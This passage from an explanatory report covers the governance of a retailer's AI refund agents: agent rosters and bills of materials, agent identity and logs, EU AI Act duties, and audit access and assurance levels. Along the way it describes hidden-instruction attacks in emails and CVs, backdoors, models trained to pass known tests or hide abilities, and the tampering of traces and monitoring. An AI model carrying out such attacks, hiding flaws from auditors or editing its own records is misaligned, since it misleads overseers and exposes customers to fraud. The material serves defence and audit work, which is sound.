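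The operator should update the card before any of the five changes in the table takes effect. The simplest way to enforce this is to build it into the software release procedure, so that the platform does not start a new version of the agent until someone has approved the new card. An owner who is leaving should hand over each agent before their last working day. If the operator cannot update the card first, for example because the provider replaced a model without notice or a manager lowered the refund limit at night to stop a fraud, it should do so on the next working day. A corrected spelling mistake or a move to an identical server can wait for the next review.

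After a new model version, changed instructions or a new link, the owner should repeat the relevant tests and recalculate the reach of each affected agent before approving the card. A new version or changed instructions can alter the model's errors, and a new link can expose an agent to messages that nobody tested it on. An update that only records the departure of the head of customer service needs no new tests, because the refund model still makes the same errors.

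### Hand-written and generated records

Records that software generates stay more current than hand-written ones. Many take the form of a bill of materials, the manufacturing term for a list of a product's parts. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A security team can use one to find out within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affects any of its products. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, introduced by the security organisation OWASP, as widely used SBOM formats.

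AI systems need extra fields because a list of software packages doesn't show where a model came from or what data shaped it. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) wrote in *AIGen* that tools for filling in these sections automatically were still scarce, and they built one. The formats also leave out some evidence that a security team would want. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of security fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found little overlap with CycloneDX. Neither format had an explicit field for evidence such as the results of security probes on a running model.

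In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents for AI bills of materials. A bill should include its author, a digital signature, the time of its last update and its "generation context", meaning the stage of the software's life at which someone produced the bill. The generation context matters when checking a running system, because if the software firm generated the bill from source code in August, it shows what the firm's programmers wrote, and the retailer's administrators may have granted other permissions since then. The G7 list also includes the flow of data between components, with protocols for communication between agents as one example.

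Several researchers have proposed bills of materials for agents. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a program that analyses source code to work out which agents can use which tools and what those tools can access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* would also record standing instructions, the initial contents of memory and connected tool servers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are add-ons that extend an agent's abilities, and records each one's version, hash and declared permissions in a format compatible with CycloneDX. However, a badly written or malicious skill may do more than it declares. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) would leave packages and models to existing bills of materials and add a record of the agent's credentials, approvals and authority. A computer can compare two versions of this record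 line by line, so a reviewer would see at once if a new release could write to the ledger.

Like generated agent cards, these lists cannot show why an agent has a permission. The G7 list has an entry for the intended area of use, such as "finance" or "healthcare", but a person has to fill it in, and it is far too broad to show what Payments is for or where its job ends. Generated records can also be wrong or incomplete. A tool that exports agents from one platform will miss those on another, though its neat output may look complete.

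Dividing the card between the software and the owner works best. The software fills in versions, tools, permissions and links, and updates them whenever they change. The owner writes the role, the reason for each permission and the rules for approval. When the software changes its part, it should mark the owner's part as "not confirmed since" that date until the owner rereads it. Otherwise, a new timestamp at the top of the card could make a year-old role description look current.

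### Linking an action to a roster entry

Suppose the finance manager questions refund 118. The payment service's log shows that the login payments-01 sent the money, and the trace shows that version 1.4 of the agent did so on Planner's instruction. An investigator can look up payments-01 on the roster and find its limits and its owner, the head of customer service. This works only if the log, the trace and the roster use the same identifier. The investigator also needs the permissions that applied on the day of the refund, which may differ from those on today's card. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted traces to record the active permissions and how the agent had proved its identity.

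That proof is often weak. Many agents log in with an API key, a long password for programs, and anyone who copies the key can use it. A signed identity is harder to steal. The operator's identity service gives Payments a private key and a certificate that links the key to payments-01. Payments signs each request with the key, and the payment service checks the signature against the certificate without receiving the key. SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, is one way to set this up. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived keys, which people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs.

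Signatures do not show which agent acted under a shared login, because a signature identifies only the key, which several agents may hold. The same problem arises when an agent runs under an employee's account. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that the person cannot credibly deny it.

Separate identities leave other gaps. A fraudster who hides instructions in an email may get Payments to send money under its own valid signature. To find the source, an investigator has to trace the instructions back through Planner and Intake to the email. Enterprise Security Tech describes government guidance with a similar scenario, in which a compromised agent approves payments and still looks legitimate in the audit logs. NIST mentions transaction tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass details of the original authorisation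 along a chain of agents. A record of human approval may not prove that anyone checked the request either, because people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A refunds clerk who approved 300 payments in an hour probably examined very few.

Traces can be false if the agent can edit them. The retailer should therefore have the payment service keep its own log, which no agent can write to, and compare it with the agents' traces. A payment in the service's log with no matching trace would suggest that an agent's recording failed, that someone deleted the entry, or that another program used the login.

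NIST has not yet turned its advice into a finished guide. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs, how investigators could link an agent's action to a person's authorisation, and how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. The project's first phase covers agents inside companies and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so it may not help a shop whose customers send their own agents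 to claim refunds.

Operators can give each agent its own login without waiting for the guide, but separate logins identify the agent only for actions taken after the change. For older entries, an investigator may be able to rule out some agents by comparing times, amounts and the agents' traces. If the evidence still fits more than one agent, the report should list all of them and mark the entry's author as unknown.

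## What an operator must be given

The retailer can check its roster to learn what its agents are doing, but only the software firm can tell it which languages the firm tested and when the firm plans to replace the model. Article 13 of the EU AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the operator in the instructions for use. Refunds for shoes fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so the retailer can ask for the same information about its refund system, but the firm has no duty under Article 13 to provide it. Suppose the retailer also buys Shortlist, a program that ranks people who apply for jobs in its shops. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 13 can apply to Shortlist.

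### When the rules apply, and to which systems

Article 13 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit checks and education as examples from Annex III, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples from Annex I. It adds that the dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if technical standards are late.

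Most AI falls outside these rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A system used in an Annex III area may also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system. In products, AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus moved machinery to its own law, where matching requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit Article 13 where existing safety law gives at least equal protection. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that high-risk open-source systems are not exempt. People who use AI privately have no operator's duties. Companies unsure whether a system is high-risk can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on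 the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include practical examples.

The exemption for older systems is the one most likely to surprise a buyer. If the provider put Shortlist on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This test applies to the type and model, not the individual copy, so a shop could buy an unchanged Shortlist in 2029 and still have no right to instructions for use. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A buyer should ask when the provider first sold this model in the EU and what it has changed since.

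### Twelve questions from Article 13

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The text requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that operators can understand. The table lists each required item as a question for the provider.

| Item | Question | When the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which company is the legal provider, and how do we contact it or its EU representative? | Always |
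| Purpose | Which decisions did you design the system for? | Always |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What did you test, what results should we expect, and what would make them worse? | Always |
| Risks | What could harm people's health, safety or rights, in proper use or in misuse you can foresee? | Always |
| Explanation | What can the system show us about why it gave an output? | Where applicable |
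| Groups | How well does it work for the groups of people we will use it on? | When appropriate |
| Data | What input does it need, and what data did you use to train and test it? | When appropriate |
| Interpretation | What does a score of 70 mean, and what should we do with it? | Where applicable |
| Planned changes | Which changes had you already decided on at the first conformity assessment? | If there are any |
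| Human oversight | Which checks did you build in, and which must we carry out? | Always |
| Upkeep | What hardware does it need, how long will it last, and how often do you update it? | Always |
| Logs | How do we collect, store and read the system's logs? | Where relevant |

Half of these items are conditional, and the provider is the first to judge whether the condition is met. If an item is missing, the retailer should ask for the reason in writing.

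An accuracy figure is useful only if the operator also knows what conditions could change it. Suppose Shortlist's provider tested it on typed CVs and found that it picked out 90% of suitable applicants. If 200 people apply to the retailer and 20 are suitable, Shortlist should miss about two of them. If the figure drops to 70% for photographed application forms, Shortlist should miss about six. Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy, so the retailer has to decide whether it can accept that accuracy. Cybersecurity comes under the same item because an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in white text, for the program to rank it first.

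Foreseeable misuse includes what sensible people do with a tool because it is convenient. A shop manager who can still see last year's scores might use them to decide whom to promote, although Shortlist was designed only for hiring. The retailer can find such cases by asking what other customers have used the product for against the provider's advice.

The provider may have no results for, say, ethnic groups because it never had the data. The Omnibus does not require operators of high-risk systems to test for bias themselves, but it exceptionally allows them to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

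The item on planned changes covers only those the provider had decided on by the initial conformity assessment, so the instructions will not include improvements its engineers think of later. The upkeep item covers how often updates come, but not what they will change.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that the provider can build human oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the operator to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. The retailer should ask Shortlist's provider to demonstrate an override, and check that an applicant stays on the list after a manager restores them.

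High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. The retailer should therefore ask for a sample log and try to reconstruct one decision from it, including the version of Shortlist, the CV it read and the manager who accepted the ranking.

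The provider also has to keep a much longer technical file under Annex IV of the Act, but that file is for authorities and assessors, and an operator should not expect to receive it.

### The operator's own duties

Once the rules apply to Shortlist, the retailer will have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the retailer must use and monitor the system according to its instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Vague instructions make these duties hard to fulfil. For example, a retailer that does not know which kinds of document Shortlist can read cannot tell whether photographed forms are suitable.

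If the retailer has reason to believe that Shortlist may be dangerous even when used as instructed, the retailer must stop using it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, the retailer must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the retailer must follow the incident-reporting rules that normally apply to the provider. Out-of-date contact details could therefore leave the retailer with an unfamiliar legal task during an emergency.

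Operators must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the operator's control. If Shortlist runs on the provider's computers and the provider keeps the logs, the retailer may have no records to store or to show a rejected applicant who complains. Before signing the contract, the retailer should make sure it includes the right to copy the logs. Six months may be too short if complaints often arrive later.

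The retailer must tell applicants that it is using Shortlist to help judge them. Employers that use a high-risk system on their own staff must inform the workers and their representatives before using it. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the operator has to prepare it using the information supplied under Article 13, so anything missing from the instructions can also be missing from the assessment.

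An operator can also become a provider, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes. The retailer could become one by adapting Planner to judge job applicants. Under the Omnibus, the software firm would then have to share enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and allow targeted access for testing. The firm would have none of these duties if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the retailer should check for that statement before adapting Planner.

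### Further questions about agents

Article 13 treats a system as a whole and has no separate items for the agents inside it. The index by Staufer and colleagues, which describes products as of the end of 2025, gives several examples of what an operator of agents should also ask.

An operator needs a list of the actions that require a person's approval, and needs to know whether they still require it when an agent starts automatically. "Human approval included" is too vague because the rules vary. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can work in the background without it. Some browser agents ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

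The retailer also needs to know whether it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. If the refund system worked that way, the retailer would have to leave every customer's email unread to stop one faulty payment. Before buying, it should have the firm disable the Payments agent while the other agents keep running. It should then check that approved claims wait in a queue, and that Payments does not pay any of them twice when it restarts.

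The firm should list every outside agent and tool that the system contacts, the company that provides it, and the data it receives. Most products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Staufer and colleagues note that agent companies have limited control over what happens with external agents and tools. For instance, Intake might use a translation service for Polish emails and so send customers' complaints to a company the retailer has never heard of. The retailer should ask who can add such connections and whether it can refuse them.

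Breeze selects its model automatically, and its customers may not learn when the selection changes. The retailer should ask which parts of the system (the model, standing instructions, filters or tools) the firm can change without notice, how much warning the firm will give of other changes, and how long the retailer can stay on the old version. The firm may need to get the answers from its own supplier. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for most open-source components. Shortlist's buyer can ask whether that agreement includes warning of model changes.

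Finally, the operator needs to know whom to call after an incident. The contact details in the instructions may lead to a sales office that is closed at night. The retailer needs the number of someone who can read the traces and freeze an agent at night, and a deadline for the firm to report incidents it discovers itself. The retailer should also give the firm a monitored contact, since OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat in a public inbox until the next day. Both sides should test these contacts in advance.

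Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, even one that is not high-risk. This includes customers who receive messages from an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the businesses that use them, so the retailer should find out whether Intake identifies itself as an AI by default.

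### What a platform and its customer cannot see

These questions are harder to answer when the operator builds the agents itself. Suppose the retailer had built its refund system by filling in templates on a platform like Breeze. The platform's engineers would know how they had tested the templates, but not that the retailer had connected one to a payment service or that some of its customers write in Polish. The retailer would know both of those facts, but could not inspect the model, which might belong to a third company. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully sees or controls what the other contributes.

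As a result, each may assume that the other has dealt with a danger. Platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. A customer who leaves the modules off may have no filter. Breeze limits agents through tool permissions and user roles. It has also undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Even good results would not show how the retailer's own agent handles a forged receipt.

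The retailer can reduce the gap by sending the platform a one-page description of the intended use, with the tasks, languages, connected tools and largest payment. It can then ask which of these conditions the platform has tested and which safeguards are off by default. The retailer still has to test the finished agent, because nobody else has it. Staufer and colleagues suggest that mutual ignorance can lead to more robust solutions, presumably because each side has to guard against the other's mistakes, but this will help only if each side knows which safeguards it is responsible for.

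The retailer is still the operator even if someone else runs the software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's transparency guidelines, which state that being a deployer "does not necessarily require technical control". For a high-risk use, the retailer could even be the provider, since the Act defines providers to include companies that develop a system and put it into service under their own name. A retailer that built its own version of Shortlist on a platform might therefore have to write the instructions for use.

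### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose the software firm's instructions for the refund system include the sentence "A human should review outputs." The retailer could comply by having a trainee glance at a list of payments once a month. A usable version would be:

> The refunds clerk on duty reviews every payment above 200 euros and every refusal above 100 euros before it takes effect. The clerk has until 5 p.m. on the next working day, and about five minutes for each case. The screen shows the customer's message and photographs, the order and the relevant returns rule. It shows Planner's decision only after the clerk has entered their own view. The clerk may reject or change that decision without asking a manager. If the clerk has not decided by the deadline, the system neither pays nor refuses, and the case goes to the head of customer service.

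Naming a job role lets the retailer check that whoever holds it has the right training and that someone covers their holidays. The trigger includes refusals because a clerk who saw only payments would never notice customers the system had wrongly turned away.

The time allowance shows whether the plan is realistic. At five minutes each, 60 cases take five hours, which one clerk can manage in a day. If the number of cases doubles, the work takes ten hours, and the retailer needs a second clerk or a higher threshold.

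The clerk needs the customer's own message because Planner's summary may repeat the mistake that the clerk is supposed to catch. Hiding Planner's decision at first is a precaution against automation bias, though the retailer should test whether it helps. The power to reject that decision matters just as much, since a clerk who needs a manager's permission to disagree will probably disagree less often.

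The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record overrides and analyse the patterns of disagreement. If the clerk rejects none of 500 decisions, either the system is very good or the clerk has stopped reading them. The retailer can find out which by adding a few invented claims with obvious faults.

The Act is this specific in one case, remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before the operator acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Elsewhere, the provider and operator have to work out the details. The firm knows where the system tends to fail and what the screen can show, while the retailer knows which employees are available.

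### When the provider does not answer

A provider may refuse to answer a question because the answer is secret or because it does not know the answer. The retailer should ask which, since a confidentiality agreement may help only if the answer is secret. If the high-risk rules apply and the question concerns a required item, the retailer can also point to Article 13 and complain to the authority.

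Contract terms work best for future conduct. The firm can promise 30 days' warning of a new model, copies of the logs, a call within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and a right to cancel without penalty if it breaks these promises. But a contract cannot produce a test result that does not exist, and a small shop may be unable to change a large platform's standard terms.

The retailer can fill some gaps with its own tests, such as running the system on past Polish claims. These tests are less informative about rare failures, and they cannot show what the firm does with customers' data.

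Narrower permissions limit the damage when the risk remains unknown. If the firm will not describe its tests against hidden instructions, the retailer can lower the limit for each refund from 500 euros to 50. With at most 40 refunds a day, the largest possible daily loss falls from 20,000 euros to 2,000. Alternatively, Payments can prepare the refunds for a clerk to send. Either change removes some of the convenience the retailer is paying for, so it can fairly ask for a lower price.

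The operator is right not to deploy the system if a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and neither tests nor tighter limits make such a mistake unlikely enough. The same is true if the operator cannot meet its legal duties without the missing answer. For instance, once the rules cover Shortlist, the retailer will have to follow the provider's instructions for use, but the provider never wrote any. Under the Act, public authorities must not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU database but is not, and they must inform the provider or distributor.

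## What an auditor must be given

Even if the software firm answers every question the retailer asks, the retailer still has only the firm's word. An auditor can test those answers and the retailer's own claims, but only with access to the evidence. What the auditor needs depends on the claim being tested, so both sides should agree on the claim's exact wording before they argue about access.

### From a claim to a finding

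An audit has five parts, in order: a claim, the evidence that would settle it, the access needed to get that evidence, a test and a finding. Suppose the retailer says that every production agent has a named owner and only the permissions it needs. A production agent handles real customers' claims, unlike a test copy. The retailer's statement contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

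| Claim | Evidence | Access | Test | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roster lists every production agent | Full roster; list of logins; traces; bills from model services | Read-only accounts on the systems that hold these records | Match running agents to cards | One running agent without a card |
| Each agent has a named owner | Cards and their earlier versions; approval records; list of staff who have left | Files; private interviews | Ask each owner what the agent does and how to stop it | An owner who has left, or who did not know the agent was theirs |
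| Each agent has only the permissions it needs | Permissions granted, with the reason for each; traces; the payment service's log | Access system; logs; a test copy of the refund system | Remove a permission from the copy and run the agent's usual tasks | A permission that no task requires, or one used through someone else's login |

The last test is necessary because traces show what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. For every claim, Records might read a customer's whole file, including the date of birth, when the order history would be enough. If the test copy handles 200 past claims just as well with only the order history, the wider permission is unnecessary for claims like those. The auditor should still ask the owner about rare tasks not covered by those claims, such as a product recall.

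The auditor should export the records personally or watch someone do it, because staff can edit a spreadsheet before sending it. Short notice also helps, because a retailer that knows the audit date weeks ahead could write the missing cards the evening before. For the same reason, the auditor needs the roster's edit history as well as its current version.

Interviews can reveal what the files omit. The auditor might ask the engineers which programs would stop working if the model service failed, which can remind them of agents they had forgotten. The refunds clerks can explain which automated messages they act on, and the person who grants permissions can describe what happens when someone asks for one in a hurry. Staff may be reluctant to contradict their managers, so the auditor should speak to them alone.

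A single unlisted agent refutes the word "every", but no search can prove that none exists. A favourable finding therefore needs the same list of sources and dates as the retailer's own check. An unfavourable one could read:

> The claim is false. On 5 October 2026, the retailer ran five production agents. The Reconciler agent had no card and no owner. The Records agent could change customer records, although none of its tasks required this. In September, the Planner agent read customer records through an engineer's login. The software firm did not let us see its monitoring tools, so we do not know whether it runs other agents on the retailer's data.

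Missing evidence limits what an auditor can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, the values it computes while processing an input, and gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access covers some of these internals. "Outside-the-box"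 access covers information beyond the model itself, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

These kinds of access can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. An auditor with the complete weights could still know nothing about who approved the model's release. To check the retailer's claim about owners and permissions, an auditor needs documents, traces and access to staff. The weights would be useless for this, and an auditor who could only send emails to Intake might never learn that Reconciler exists.

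Other claims concern the model's behaviour, for example that hidden instructions cannot make the refund system approve a fraudulent request. An auditor can begin by sending the system fraudulent emails. Casper and colleagues accept that such queries are useful but give several reasons why they are not enough.

Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss unusual failures, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone planted during training). A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without removing the flaw. Queries also test all the components together. If the refund system rejects a fraudulent email, the auditor can't tell whether the model detected the fraud or a filter blocked the message, which matters if a fraudster later gets past the filter.

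A program with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden output, instead of trying changes at random. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities the developer trained the model to hide. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model could refuse every dangerous request in a black-box test and still have this weakness.

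Querying a model can reveal a failure, but it provides only weak evidence that there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could collect thousands of even-handed answers without ruling this out. If a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) could not determine from the model's internal computations whether a user had expressed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might find what the first one missed.

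Some of the paper's evidence also shows how much outsiders can do without access to a model's internals. Researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. They did need access to the open model's internals.

Cen and Alur argue for queries in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the system people use. It works for any type of model and carries less risk than stronger access. They leave open when an auditor needs more access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than a reader might expect from the titles. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, recommends matching access to the scope of the audit. For instance, an auditor checking how robust a language model's guardrails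 are would benefit from having the weights, to test whether fine-tuning removes the guardrails. The chain applies this sensible rule by starting from the claim.

The retailer cannot grant all of this access, because the software firm holds the code and the laboratory holds the weights. Diakopoulos notes that an audit of a whole system may need access to several companies. The retailer should write its auditor's right to see the firm's records into the original contract, because the firm has little reason to agree to it once a dispute has begun.

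### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to worry about deep access. A leaked model could give rivals years of expensive work, and criminals could use it without its safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google argued that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and describe three kinds of protection.

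The technical protection is an interface that runs the auditor's tests on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave them. The auditor might develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to secure because some test results could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version in which secure hardware protects both the model and the tests, but only on small systems that were not in production, according to Brundage and colleagues.

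Physical protection means bringing the auditors to the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The developer can provide monitored computers and prevent the auditors from taking anything away. Brundage and colleagues would also keep the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare for the next round.

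Legal protection includes confidentiality agreements, rules on conflicts of interest and penalties for auditors who break them. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether laboratories could enforce such terms on auditors as well as on employees without outside legal structures. But they point out that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

These replies are convincing for documents and traces, which an auditor can read on a screen without keeping a copy, but less complete for the weights of the most advanced models. In both cases, secrecy is a better reason to restrict what the auditor may take away than to restrict what the auditor may see. Access has also widened since January 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote that the known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had been black-box. In 2026, for example, OpenAI let METR read unredacted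 transcripts.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean three weeks of queries or three years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. The levels are meant for frontier AI companies, whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
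| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Negligence; hand-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
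| AAL-3, high | Years; full model internals, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

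Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable, but expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and governments invested heavily.

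No shoe retailer would pay these prices, but the levels help interpret the result of a smaller audit. With the time and access of AAL-1, an auditor would read the retailer's roster, interview a few managers and probably miss Reconciler. At AAL-2, the auditor would also sample the logs and might find it. At AAL-3, the auditor could spend months searching all the logs. An auditor at any level could truthfully report finding no unlisted agents, but the report would be much stronger evidence that none exist if it came from an AAL-3 audit.

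Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one part of it. They use the term portfolio blindness for the error of examining the best-behaved product and overlooking, for example, an internal tool with broader permissions. Another error is configuration drift, in which a finding, like an agent card, goes out of date when the company changes a filter or adds a tool. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about the retailer's roster should therefore lapse on the day someone adds an agent, even if the next audit is months away.

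The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how much more the higher ones detect. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became common. Listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Still, the scale lists what each level can miss, which a company's announcement of a successful audit may leave out.

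### Annex IV and the missing roster

In the European Union, the fullest file on a high-risk system is the technical documentation the provider must prepare under Annex IV of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the text as of 1 May 2026, before the July amendments. The annex's nine points apply only as far as they are relevant to the system. An auditor who obtained the file for Shortlist, the recruitment program, could use it as follows.

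| Point | Contents | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, user interface, instructions for use, links to outside systems | Whether the customer has the version that the file describes |
| 2 | Development: design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Whether signed and dated test reports support the advertised accuracy |
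| 3 | Limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, controls | Whether the instructions for use omit a known weakness |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Whether an average hides the most harmful errors |
| 5 | Risk management | Whether someone dealt with each risk |
| 6 | Changes during the system's life | Which test results are older than the latest change |
| 7 | Technical standards applied, or the alternatives used | What to measure the system against |
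| 8 | The EU declaration of conformity | Who vouched for the system |
| 9 | Plan for monitoring after the sale | Whether the provider follows up customers' reports of faults |

The Annex does not specify who may read the file. Under Article 11 of the Act, the file is meant to let national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems) assess whether the system complies. A private auditor working for the retailer belongs to neither group and needs the provider's permission. The retailer could ask for only the parts relevant to the claim, such as the test reports, which the provider may release more readily than the whole file.

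Annex IV does not mention an agent roster, but two of its items come close. Point 1(b) covers how the system interacts with hardware or software outside it, including other AI systems. Point 2(c) requires a description of the architecture that explains "how software components build on or feed into each other". If a high-risk system consists of several agents, it would be hard to explain its architecture without naming them and their links. Annex IV therefore implies a duty to list the agents, but this is an interpretation of its wording.

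Even on this reading, the list would not be a full roster. A provider could submit a diagram of five boxes joined by arrows without naming an owner for any of them, and point 2(c) does not require each agent's permissions. The items on human oversight and cybersecurity might cover some permissions, but they describe measures for the system as a whole. The provider also supplies the file, so it would not include an agent that the retailer connected after buying the system.

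American law has no clear equivalent either. The Illinois audit law discussed below does not name an agent roster, and neither does the official digest of California's AB 1405. The digest does mention an older California requirement to inventory high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Lawmakers can therefore require a list, but this one covers systems rather than agents and does not apply to private companies. An auditor who wants an agent roster will usually have to rely on the contract, or argue that nobody can verify an operator's controls without knowing which agents they apply to.

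### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois, California and New York have comparable laws on frontier AI, but only the Illinois law, SB 315, passed in 2026, requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The enrolled text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this requirement to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

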